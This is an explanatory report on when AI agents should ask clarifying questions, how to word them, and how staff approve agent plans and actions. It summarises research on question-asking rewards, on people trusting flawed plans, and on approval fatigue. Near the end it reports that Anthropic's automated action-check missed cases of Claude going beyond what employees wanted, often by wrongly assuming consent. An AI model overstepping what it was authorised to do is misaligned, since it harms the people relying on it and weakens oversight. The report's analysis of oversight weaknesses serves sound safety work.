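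When Pu and colleagues removed constraints from MCP-Atlas tasks, being able to ask questions raised Opus 4.5's success rate from 36.7% to 77.5%. Huang and colleagues estimated that answers would add very little when constraints were missing, because their agents rarely asked. The two teams use the word "constraint" differently. Most of the examples that Pu and colleagues give are details needed to produce the result, such as a budget for a flight or what counts as a "top" customer. An agent is likely to notice that such a detail is missing while doing the job, but it can finish the job without discovering a ban on opening certain files.

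The simulated user also makes asking look better than it would be in an office, because it always had the missing detail and always replied. In terms of the rule, q was high and the delay did no harm. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may ask at different rates.

### Telling the agent whether anyone is free to answer

Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent asks less when the person's time is scarce. They added one of three notes to Sonnet 4.5's standing instructions for the MCP-Atlas tasks. When the agent couldn't ask at all, it met an average of 39.3% of each task's requirements.

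| What the note told the agent | Questions asked | Requirements met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user is sitting with you, waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |
| The user is doing other work but is available | 241 | 63.1% |
| No note | 186 | 62.6% |
| The user is very busy and shouldn't be disturbed | 124 | 56.0% |

Extra questions brought less and less benefit. Going from the busy user to no note added 62 questions and raised the score by 6.6 points. Going from no note to the waiting user added 80 more questions but raised the score by only 2.3 points.

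The agent was also fairly good at telling which gaps mattered. It asked an average of 0.99 questions per run when the user was waiting and the missing detail was essential, compared with 0.22 when the user was busy and the agent could infer the detail.

However, the notes also gave the agent instructions. The one about the waiting user ended with "Do not guess", and the one about the busy user told the agent to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The test can't separate the effect of these instructions from the effect of the user's situation, and it covered only one model. An officer who wants similar results should include both the situation and the instruction, for example, "I'm at my desk until four, so ask me if you're unsure which suppliers count."

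Telling an agent that someone is busy amounts to raising c. That is sensible for archiving, but it shouldn't change much for deletion. Even if an interruption took an hour of the officer's time instead of six minutes, that would still be well below the expected loss of five hours.

### Training a model to ask

Ordinary training mostly rewards answers, so models don't reliably learn from it when to ask. Several research teams have therefore tried rewarding questions directly. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

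Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe a method called CIGAsk that gives a model one reward for asking a useful question and another for asking at the right time. Suppose a user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a financial table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model can answer, or it can first ask a simulated user who knows which year is meant.

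To score a question, the software uses a second copy of the model that training never changes. It measures how probable this fixed copy finds the correct answer, first without the user's reply and then with it. The score is the difference between the two logarithms:

information gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

Suppose the probability is 0.4 without the reply. The model asks which year the user means, the user says 2019, and the probability rises to 0.8. The gain is log 0.8 − log 0.4 = 0.69 (natural logarithms), which the method multiplies by 0.3 to give the question a reward of about 0.21. If the model had asked, "Could you tell me more?" and the reply hadn't mentioned the year, the probability would have stayed near 0.4 and the reward near zero. These probabilities are invented, but the formula and the 0.3 are from the paper.

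This reward can't teach a model that never asks questions, because there is no question to score. The second reward addresses this by comparing the model's behaviour with a label that records whether the query was ambiguous.

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

A third reward, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one. The model makes five attempts at each query, and training favours the attempts that did better than the others. The software scales the reward for the question separately from the other two before combining all three.

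The fixed copy matters because a model in training keeps changing. If that model also scored the questions, the reward could drift with it.

Li and colleagues tested this with a small model of seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Before reinforcement learning, the model never asked a clarifying question, even though it had been trained on conversations that included them. Afterwards, it asked on 87% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones, and the score for its answers rose from 0.581 to 0.795. When the researchers only prompted the original model to choose between asking and answering, it asked more often on clear queries (41%) than on ambiguous ones (33%).

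Only 16% of queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so a 26% error rate on clear queries leads to many unnecessary questions. Out of 100 queries, the trained model would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, making about three in five of its questions unnecessary. Whether that is too many depends on c and L, but the reward includes neither. Failing to ask lowers the reward by 0.3 whether a wrong guess would spoil a footnote or erase a register.

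CIGAsk also works only on questions about tables and text. The model answers without changing anything, so the results show that training can teach a model to spot ambiguity, but not that the model will stop before taking a damaging action.

### Training for agents that use tools

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a similar reward for agents that handle retail orders and airline bookings. A separate model, the clarifier, decides whether to ask the user a question. Its reward is how much the user's answer raises the probability it assigns to the user's true goal. If it doesn't ask, that probability stays the same, so the reward is zero.

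During training, the simulated user had to withhold information unless the clarifier asked a specific, relevant question. A more helpful user might answer a vague question by describing the whole goal, and the clarifier would then be rewarded without learning to ask good questions.

Across five agents, the clarifier raised success by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps. In a closer test that used one small model as the clarifier, success rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. The untrained clarifier intervened 4.2 times per task on average and didn't help, while the trained one intervened 1.3 times. These gains are small, and the agents usually failed the tasks.

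The clarifier also acts only after the agent has received a result from a tool. That works well when the first step is a search that returns two matching orders, but if the first step deletes records, the question comes too late to prevent the deletion.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, rewards the quality of the question. A second language model judges whether each question is clear, specific and relevant to the missing information. The model being trained also gets a reward for putting its reasoning and its question in the right format, but none for completing the task. Its success rate on conversations about bookings and similar services still rose from 25.63% to 46.17%, slightly above the 44.08% of the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.

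Deng and colleagues also tried a judge of question quality, with worse results. It did as well as their own reward on retail orders, the kind of task used in training, but success on airline bookings fell from 14.3% to 8.0%. The two findings may be compatible because Acikgoz and colleagues built their training conversations from the same collection they used for testing. A judge may teach a model to ask good-looking questions on familiar tasks without teaching it which facts matter in a new one. Performance on unfamiliar tasks matters more to an office, because it can't retrain a model for each department.

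### Separating two kinds of doubt

Most offices buy access to a model and can't train it, but Matsnev's method needs only a change to the prompt. At every step, the agent reports two numbers from 0 to 1. Action confidence is how sure it is that the next action will help with the task as it understands it. Request uncertainty is how likely it thinks it is that the request lacks an important detail. If request uncertainty reaches a set threshold, the software makes the agent ask.

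A single confidence score doesn't distinguish uncertainty about how to do a task from uncertainty about what the user wants. An agent shopping for a shirt should compare the options carefully if it is unsure because the shop has hundreds of similar shirts, but it should ask if it is unsure because the user never mentioned a size. For the supplier request, the agent may be certain how to archive a record without knowing whether open contracts matter.

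Matsnev tested this on simulated online shopping and household tasks, with details missing from half of them. He graded the agent's decisions to ask with an F1 score, which is high only if the agent asks about most incomplete requests and few complete ones. On the household tasks, separating the two kinds of doubt produced an average F1 score across five models that was 73% higher than with a single confidence score, and 36% higher than with a version that also kept past scores in the agent's memory.

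Pu and colleagues found that when they told GPT-5.2 to plan explicitly before acting, it asked questions in 80% of runs, the most of the four approaches they compared. They think planning reveals more uncertainty. Planning helped with details the agent couldn't do without, but the simplest approach had the highest success overall.

An office could adapt Matsnev's threshold to the stakes. If request uncertainty is a fair estimate of the chance of a wrong guess, the basic rule sets the threshold at c/L, which is 0.2 for archiving and 0.002 for deletion. But the uncertainty estimate comes from a model that may be overconfident, and 0.002 is so low that the agent would have to ask before nearly every deletion anyway.

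The methods above all teach or prompt an agent to notice missing information, but none makes the decision whether to ask depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Ji and colleagues found a similar weakness in existing agents, which asked only slightly more often when the potential damage was higher.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies also write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists one default from the February 2025 version as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". By October 2025, OpenAI had tied this more closely to agents, saying that a model should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions "as appropriate". Like the basic rule, this links the decision to ask to a particular action and not just to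 the wording of the request. It gives no threshold, so the model has to judge when asking is appropriate.

OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world (*Our approach to the Model Spec*, March 2026). An agent that follows this guidance would choose a sensible layout for the officer's email without asking, but would be much more careful about who receives it.

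OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. One is faithfulness to human intent, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection under it on how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want. Such context can raise p without interrupting anyone. It can also make the agent more confident without making its guess any better, for example if the officer wanted suppliers deleted last year but the rules have since changed. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the old and new versions "philosophically and practically similar", so the company's general approach to asking has probably not changed much.

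Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude and says that it plays a crucial part in training. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same.

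### How often Claude stops in real use

The same report has some of the few published figures on how often an agent asks real users questions. Anthropic analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. As tasks became more complex, its questions also increased faster than users' interruptions. According to Cosmic, a software vendor that summarised the findings, Claude Code asked a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted in 7.1%.

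Missing information in the request accounted for only some of Claude's stops. Anthropic had Claude sort the common reasons into groups:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
| --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords, keys or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

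Judging by the largest group, questions often come up after the agent has looked into the task and found more than one way to do it. The officer may therefore have to answer questions that even the most careful request could not have prevented.

Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan first, could also affect the rates. The users were mostly doing software work and could often test the result. The comparison is also based on task complexity, whereas the basic rule depends on potential loss, and a very simple task such as deleting 180 suppliers can cause a large loss.

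In a separate sample of nearly a million uses of tools by agents built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that always asked before such actions would ask about once every 125 actions. But almost half of the sample was software engineering, and an agent that emails suppliers all day would have to ask much more often. It could ask less often by drafting all the emails first and asking once before sending them.

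## How to word a question that staff can answer

An agent working on the supplier request might ask the purchasing officer, "What exclusion criteria apply to the deactivation operation?" The question is important, but the officer may not realise that it concerns open contracts. Even a plainly worded question won't help if the officer doesn't know the answer.

### What people can answer

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied questions about bug reports, which describe a software fault for a programmer or agent to fix. They took 112 reports that expert reviewers had rated badly incomplete and sorted the missing information into six kinds: what is going wrong, what should happen instead, how to make the fix, outside documents, the steps that trigger the fault, and software versions.

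To see which kinds of information mattered, they removed different combinations from complete reports, and an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then estimated each kind's share of the effect with Shapley values, which average how much each kind adds to different combinations of the others. Information about what is going wrong had the largest estimated share, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the ranking is tentative.

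The paper concludes that the information people most often leave out is not what the agent most needs. This depends on figures that the paper reports inconsistently. In the text, 65% of the incomplete reports lack the expected behaviour and 33% lack the error, but a table has these the other way round. If the table is right, people most often leave out the error, which is also what the agent most needs.

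The next step was to find out which questions people could answer. Two OpenAI models wrote questions about 500 incomplete reports. One of them, GPT-5, then labeled a question answerable if the full report contained the answer and the incomplete one didn't. Answerable questions tended to differ from unanswerable ones in four ways. The office examples below are invented.

| Answerable questions ask for | Answerable | Unanswerable | Office version |
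| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence the person can share | The error record | The order in which internal components run | "Can you send me the supplier list you use?" |
| A precise value | The software version in use | The best version to use | "From what date should I count orders?" |
| A small piece of information | A ten-line example | A description of the whole system | "Can you name one supplier you want removed?" |
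| Something the person can do or observe | The output of a test | What would happen after a redesign | "Does this supplier's page show a contract?" |

These differences were statistically significant but small. The right technical depth also depends on who is answering, since a programmer can easily find an error record that would baffle a purchasing officer. The definition of an unanswerable question has limits too, because it included questions about a software version that the full report never mentioned, even though a real person could have looked it up.

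Asking more questions didn't reliably help. Success levelled off as the number of questions rose, and a smaller share of them could be answered. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think useless questions and replies cancel out the benefit of the extra useful ones.

### Rewarding better questions

They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to write the questions. Rewarding it for the agent's eventual success would have meant running the agent on a whole task for every set of questions, so a language model scored each set from 0 to 1 on four measures instead:

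1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
2. Diversity is the share that aren't close copies of one another or of questions about other reports.
3. Answerability is the share whose answers appear in the full report.
4. Relevance is higher when the questions seek the kinds of information that mattered most to success.

The reward is the average of the four:

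reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

If one question in a set of four asks for something already in the report, the set scores 0.75 for non-redundancy. A set that scores too low on one measure gets no reward and isn't scored on the next. Non-redundancy comes first because a model could otherwise easily score well on answerability by asking for facts it already has.

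The researchers tested the questions on 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 playing the user and answering from the full report.

| Source of questions | Questions per report | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Full report, no questions needed | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions, and the number of reports they solved differed by only three. For a report about unwanted spaces in a PDF, GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, which someone with no technical training could probably supply.

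When the researchers left answerability out of the reward, the share of tasks solved dropped to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions. They take this as evidence that unanswerable questions are harmful. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, which seems too little to explain the drop. An earlier version of the model had a higher share of answerable questions, 38.2%, but solved only 24.2% of tasks, perhaps because it asked only 1.5 questions per report. Questions have to be answerable to help, but the agent also has to ask enough of the right ones.

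### Several questions in one

Pu and colleagues used a language model to check 920 runs from their LHAW tests for faults in the questions agents asked. The most common fault was poor question quality, mainly because agents bundled several questions into one. The model flagged quality faults in 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's runs and 97% of GPT-5.2's, though these rates depend on how it applied the written definitions it was given.

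The next table averages the results for five models.

| Fault | All runs with questions | Failed runs with questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor question quality | 67% | 71% |
| Asking about the wrong thing | 41% | 58% |
| Asking too little | 26% | 48% |

Quality faults were almost as common across all runs as in failed runs, so compound questions don't seem to have caused many failures in this test. That may be because the simulated user had instructions to answer every part it could. A busy officer might answer the first part and overlook the rest.

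Asking too little was much more common in failed runs than in successful ones. This doesn't prove that another question would have made the failed runs succeed. A run could be counted as asking too little if the agent had recovered less than half of the missing information, and an agent missing that much is likely to fail anyway. The result is compatible with the plateau in the bug-report study, because five questions about one gap still leave the other gaps open.

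### Five ways to ask

The officer did not specify whether to archive suppliers with open contracts. An agent could ask about this in several ways, which require different things of the officer.

| Form | Example | What the officer has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open question | "Are there any exceptions?" | Think of the exceptions unprompted |
| Choice between readings | "Does 'inactive' mean no recent orders, or no recent orders and no contract?" | Understand how the readings differ |
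| Concrete example | "These 25 have open contracts. Archive them too?" | Judge a case the agent has found |
| Preview of the outcome | A list of all 180 suppliers with their new status | Spot what is wrong in the list |
| Stated assumption | "I'll leave out suppliers with open contracts unless you object." | Notice the sentence and reply in time |

Open questions are the hardest for the officer to answer well, because people tend not to think of exceptions when they write instructions. They are also the easiest for the agent to write, and are still the right form when the agent cannot identify any possible answers.

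Some evidence from real people favours offering choices. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works out what program a user wants by asking multiple-choice questions. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the result have one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record? In a study of 18 computer science students, they answered such questions 38% more accurately than questions that asked them to give the correct output for a particular input.

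The tool picks questions that rule out many readings whatever the answer is. It measures this as

disambiguation power = 1 − (most readings left by any one answer ÷ all readings)

The supplier request has eighteen possible readings. Asking which of three things the officer meant by "clear out" leaves six, so the question's power is 1 − 6/18, or about 0.67. Asking about the contracts leaves nine, for a power of 0.5. The formula therefore ranks the "clear out" question first. But it leaves out how much harm a wrong guess would do, so an agent that also weighs that harm might ask about the contracts first.

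The options also have to cover every reading without overlapping. Otherwise the officer may have to choose an answer that is only partly right.

An earlier study, *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015), tested questions that used concrete examples. In it, 29 people extracted data from text files by highlighting examples of what they wanted. When several programs fitted the highlights, the software found a place where their results differed and asked which was right, for example "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". These questions significantly reduced errors without taking people longer. Letting people browse plain-English descriptions of the programs also reduced errors, but participants slightly preferred the questions. Most of the participants had programming experience.

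The two findings may differ because Barnaby and colleagues' students had to produce the right output for an example, which they found hard, whereas Mayer and colleagues' participants only had to choose between results they could see. Participants in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023) also found it mentally demanding to come up with examples of what they didn't want. The agent should therefore find the 25 suppliers itself and show them to the officer.

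Previews have a similar advantage because people who can't program can still look over a program's output, as *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) points out. The paper cites a study in which users found it less useful to inspect the program itself. But in a list of 180 names, an officer will probably miss the open contracts unless the preview marks them.

A stated assumption takes the least effort, but none of these experiments tested it with real people. Agents may also be bad at judging which assumptions to ask about. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested agents that turn engineering briefs into design calculations. Letting one agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. Limiting questions to items the agent had marked as assumed eliminated the unnecessary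 questions, but also lost three correct results because the agent didn't ask about its own assumptions.

The best form of question probably depends on the problem with the instruction. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) distinguish user mistakes, missing details and references that fit several things on the screen, and suggest that each may need a different kind of question. They checked these categories with 20 people who used an agent that a researcher was secretly operating, but didn't measure which questions worked best. When two suppliers have similar names, the agent need only ask the officer to choose between them, but a question about an exception the officer may have forgotten needs a concrete example.

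### Questions about the supplier request

| Bad question | What is wrong with it | Better question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Could you provide more details?" | The officer can't tell what is missing. | "Should I archive these suppliers, which blocks new orders but keeps their records, or delete them permanently?" |
| "Which status code should I write to the vendor table?" | It asks about the inside of the system. | None. The agent should look this up. |
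| "What counts as inactive, who is everyone, and are there exceptions?" | It combines three questions, and the last is too open. | "Who should get the email: the purchasing team, all staff, or the suppliers?" The others follow separately. |
| "Should I exclude vendors with active obligations?" | The wording is abstract, and the officer can't see which suppliers it affects. | "25 of the 180 suppliers have open contracts, including the emergency repair firm. Should I leave all 25 unchanged, archive all 25, or treat some differently?" |

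The last question also needs an option for an officer who doesn't know or can't decide. The agent can ask it only after checking the contracts system. Huang and colleagues found that agents rarely ask about a limit they haven't been told about, so better wording won't help unless something prompts the agent to look. An officer could prompt it by writing, "Before you change anything, show me any suppliers that might need different treatment."

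### Answers that turn out to be wrong

Most tests of clarifying questions use simulated users who have the correct answer in front of them. Real people are less reliable, as Zou, Kanoulas and Liu found in an online shopping experiment (*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, 2020). Participants read a product description. After it disappeared, they answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to questions from a system trying to find the product.

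In one group of 53 people, 73.1% of answers were right, 9.6% were "not sure" and 17.3% were wrong. In a second group of 48, the figures were 78.3%, 9.5% and 12.2%. So even with a "not sure" button, about one in five definite answers in the first group and one in seven in the second were wrong. *Learning to Ask* (2024) reports a similar error rate of 12% among 26 people, who said they were willing to answer about six questions on average.

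People may not notice that a question has confused them. In the first group, 98% said the questions were easy, and wrong answers took about as long as right ones. People nearly always answered some questions wrong, which suggests the wording of those questions was at fault.

Wrong answers also led to more questions. The first group, whose answers the system corrected without telling them, answered a median of seven questions per product. The second group, whose answers the system used as given, answered a median of 14. The share of people who stopped because they were tired was 14% in the first group and 34% in the second.

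The officer would probably do better on familiar suppliers than these participants did on products they had just read about. Questions about retention rules or another department's contracts might be more like those in the experiment. An "I don't know" option is worth including, but the agent should also repeat what it understood before acting on an answer if doing so could cause serious damage.

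Questions can still help when real people answer them. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people wrote their own requests, and an assistant trained to ask questions got closer to the result they wanted than one without that training. The trained assistant had no significant advantage when people answered only one question or none. Its conversations were about 190 words longer for the same number of questions, but they took less time overall, averaging 440 seconds compared with 534 for the untrained assistant.

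### Checking less after a good question

A well-worded question can make people less careful with the result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For instance, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves within a week might be recommended one they could install themselves but that would arrive after two weeks.

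| | No questions | Questions first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted wrong recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. They also felt less need to double-check. They may have felt the matter was settled, or the recommendation may have seemed right because it matched their stated preference. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

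An officer who has just chosen "archive" might likewise pay less attention to which suppliers the agent archived. Asking is still worthwhile because good answers should also make mistakes rarer, whereas Zheng and colleagues kept the number of mistakes the same in both groups. If the acceptance rates stayed at 39% and 52%, asking would have to cut wrong results by more than a quarter to reduce the number of accepted mistakes. The participants didn't have to live with their choices, so people might check more carefully in real work.

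The experiment also suggests that people may miss a bad default or a wrong assumption. Even without questions, they accepted 39% of the wrong recommendations, although the requirements were on the same screen and the instructions told them to compare the two. An agent shouldn't treat silence as agreement when a mistake would be serious. If it suggests a default, it should choose the option that is easiest to undo, such as leaving the 25 suppliers unchanged.

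### When someone else should answer

The officer knows what they meant by "clear out", but may not know whether the emergency repair contract is still in use, and may not have the authority to delete records that finance has to keep. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) describes research on clarifying questions in online discussions. Someone other than the original poster answered some of the questions, and nobody answered others, but the original poster was very likely to answer questions about which meaning they had intended.

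An agent should therefore ask the officer what result is wanted, the contract's owner whether the contract is still in use, and finance or the records manager which retention rules apply. Someone who knows a fact may also lack the authority to act on it. For example, a colleague in purchasing may know that nobody has used a supplier for years but have no right to delete its records. The agent should include "This isn't my decision" among the answers it offers, and ask anyone who chooses it who does decide. The owner of a saved agent can put those names in its instructions, since a colleague who starts the monthly run may not know them.

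The new person hasn't seen the original request, so the agent has to explain it: "Purchasing wants to archive suppliers with no orders in the past year. That would block new orders to the emergency repair firm, whose contract you manage. Do you still need to be able to order from them?" The agent is asking for a fact here, so it may still need somebody's approval before it makes the change. If the officer has settled everything else, the agent can archive the 155 suppliers without contracts while it waits for a reply, and leave the other 25 alone.

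## Approving a plan and limiting what the agent may change

The purchasing officer has decided to leave the 25 suppliers with open contracts alone, which leaves 155 to archive. The agent may still have misunderstood something that neither of them mentioned. It can show the officer its plan before it changes the register, and the software around it can limit what it can change. The limits matter because approval is a weak check. In one study of 248 people, participants trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones.

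### Restating a request in steps

*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early tool that showed spreadsheet users how it had interpreted their requests. The user typed a request, an OpenAI model turned it into program code, and the tool ran the code without displaying it. The tool then used fixed rules to translate the code into numbered steps in plain English, so the steps described what the code had done. The user could edit the steps and run them again. If a language model only paraphrases the request, it can repeat "inactive suppliers" and still search for something else.

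In the paper's example, a journalist with a table of astronauts asks for each one's average mission length. The steps show that the tool divided each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS", the label for a space shuttle flight, appeared in their list of missions. Some astronauts never flew on the shuttle, so their results are blank. The journalist sees the blanks, reads the steps and corrects the way the tool counts missions.

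Without the blanks, the journalist might never have read the steps. One astronaut in the table, Joseph Acaba, spent 3,307 hours in space on one shuttle mission and one Soyuz mission. His correct average is 1,653.5 hours per mission, but the faulty step gives 3,307, which looks like a normal result.

Liu and colleagues compared this tool with one that gave general advice on writing requests, with 12 people using each. Everyone finished all three tasks, and the groups didn't differ significantly in time or number of attempts. The restated steps helped people understand what the tool could do and gave them a greater sense of control. But 14 of the 24 participants had at least moderate programming experience, so the study is weak evidence of whether nontechnical staff would find errors this way.

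When the researchers ran the restated steps as a new request, the output matched the original about 85% of the time. An agent should therefore carry out the exact plan the officer approved, because if it reinterprets the approved wording, it may do something the officer never checked.

### Workflows that people can read

A saved agent may have a workflow, which sets out its steps and the conditions for each one. *AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a format that puts ordinary sentences into a structured outline, with a matching flowchart. In a survey, 23 people saw the same workflow in this format and in LangGraph, which uses the programming language Python. Participants generally found AgentSPEX easier to read and to start from, but most preferred LangGraph for complex workflows. Some called AgentSPEX "accessible to non-coders", though nearly all of them had programming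 experience. The survey recorded preferences and didn't test whether anyone could find mistakes in a workflow.

A readable flowchart can make mistakes harder to find. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly, using three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process seemed reasonable. In a later test with 12 people, a display built around requirements and assumptions helped people find errors faster but barely improved their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error.

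These participants were reviewing finished work, but plans have the same weakness. "Find suppliers with no recent orders, check their contracts, archive the rest" is a reasonable process even if the agent uses the wrong cutoff date for "recent".

A workflow can also be well formed and still do the wrong job. In *Chat2Workflow*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models build workflows from written requests. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, passed the checks on format and logic 80% of the time, but its workflows gave correct results in only 60% of test cases. The officer may therefore learn more from a trial run on five suppliers than from a diagram.

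### Whether people notice a flawed plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan approval with 248 participants, who supervised an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. Depending on their group, they could edit the agent's plan, correct its actions as it worked, do both, or do neither. Three of the original plans were correct and three had flaws.

The next table gives the share of people who trusted each plan in the two groups that couldn't edit it. The last column gives the results when the agent worked without human involvement.

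| Task | Original plan | People who trusted it | Correct results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 84–87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans 87% of the time, as often as the correct ones. The flawed credit card plan usually worked anyway, but the currency plan never did. It put two exchanges into one step, and the software could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan still made sense as ordinary English.

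A nontechnical reader can probably spot a strange step in a plan, such as deleting invoices during a supplier clear-out, but a wrong plan that looks normal is much harder to catch. "Archive suppliers with no orders since 1 December 2025" seems fine unless the reader knows that the register records an order only when the invoice arrives. Technical training may not solve this problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested 36 people on programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or wrong without any obvious sign. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects, partly because they made only generic checks.

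The trip to Japan shows another limit of plan approval. The plan was correct, but the agent then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could correct its actions along the way, success rose from 6% to 23%.

Editing the plans made them slightly worse on average, mainly because people damaged correct ones. When people could edit plans but not correct the agent's actions, success at setting alarms was 75%, compared with 95% when they could do neither. Editing did improve the currency plan, though success reached only 10%. Being involved during the work helped more consistently than editing the plan, but both were mentally tiring, and no approach was clearly best across all six tasks.

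The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so its failure rates are long out of date. People's trust in plausible plans may not have changed as much, and a newer model can probably write an even more convincing flawed plan.

The officer is most likely to spot a mistake in a plan if it includes details they can compare with what they already know. The plan could give the number of suppliers, the date and the rule for counting orders, then name the suppliers that only just qualify. If the officer sees a firm they telephoned last week on that list, they have a reason to question the rule.

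### Approving one action at a time

Many agents ask for permission before each action that changes something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after many of these prompts. It reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

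Neither figure proves that people weren't reading. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, of which seven are harmful. Someone who reads carefully and refuses exactly those seven approves 93%, and so does someone who refuses seven at random. But the second person stops, on average, only 0.49 harmful requests (7 × 0.07). Telling them apart requires knowing what share of the harmful requests each person refuses.

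Anthropic measured inattention among 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic used the result to support replacing the prompts with an automated check. Even so, the result is much better evidence of inattention than the 93%.

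Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. The rejection rate doesn't measure how many flawed plans they caught.

The automated check uses a model to review each action, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. In most of the missed cases, it flagged the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic instructs the check that "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch, and the same reasoning should apply to "clear out the inactive suppliers". In October 2026, the company said the check would soon become the default in most Claude apps on its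 individual and team plans, so some office staff will rarely see an approval prompt.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the most relevant test for office staff. In it, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had asked for. One group approved every action, another relied on an automated check, and the third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

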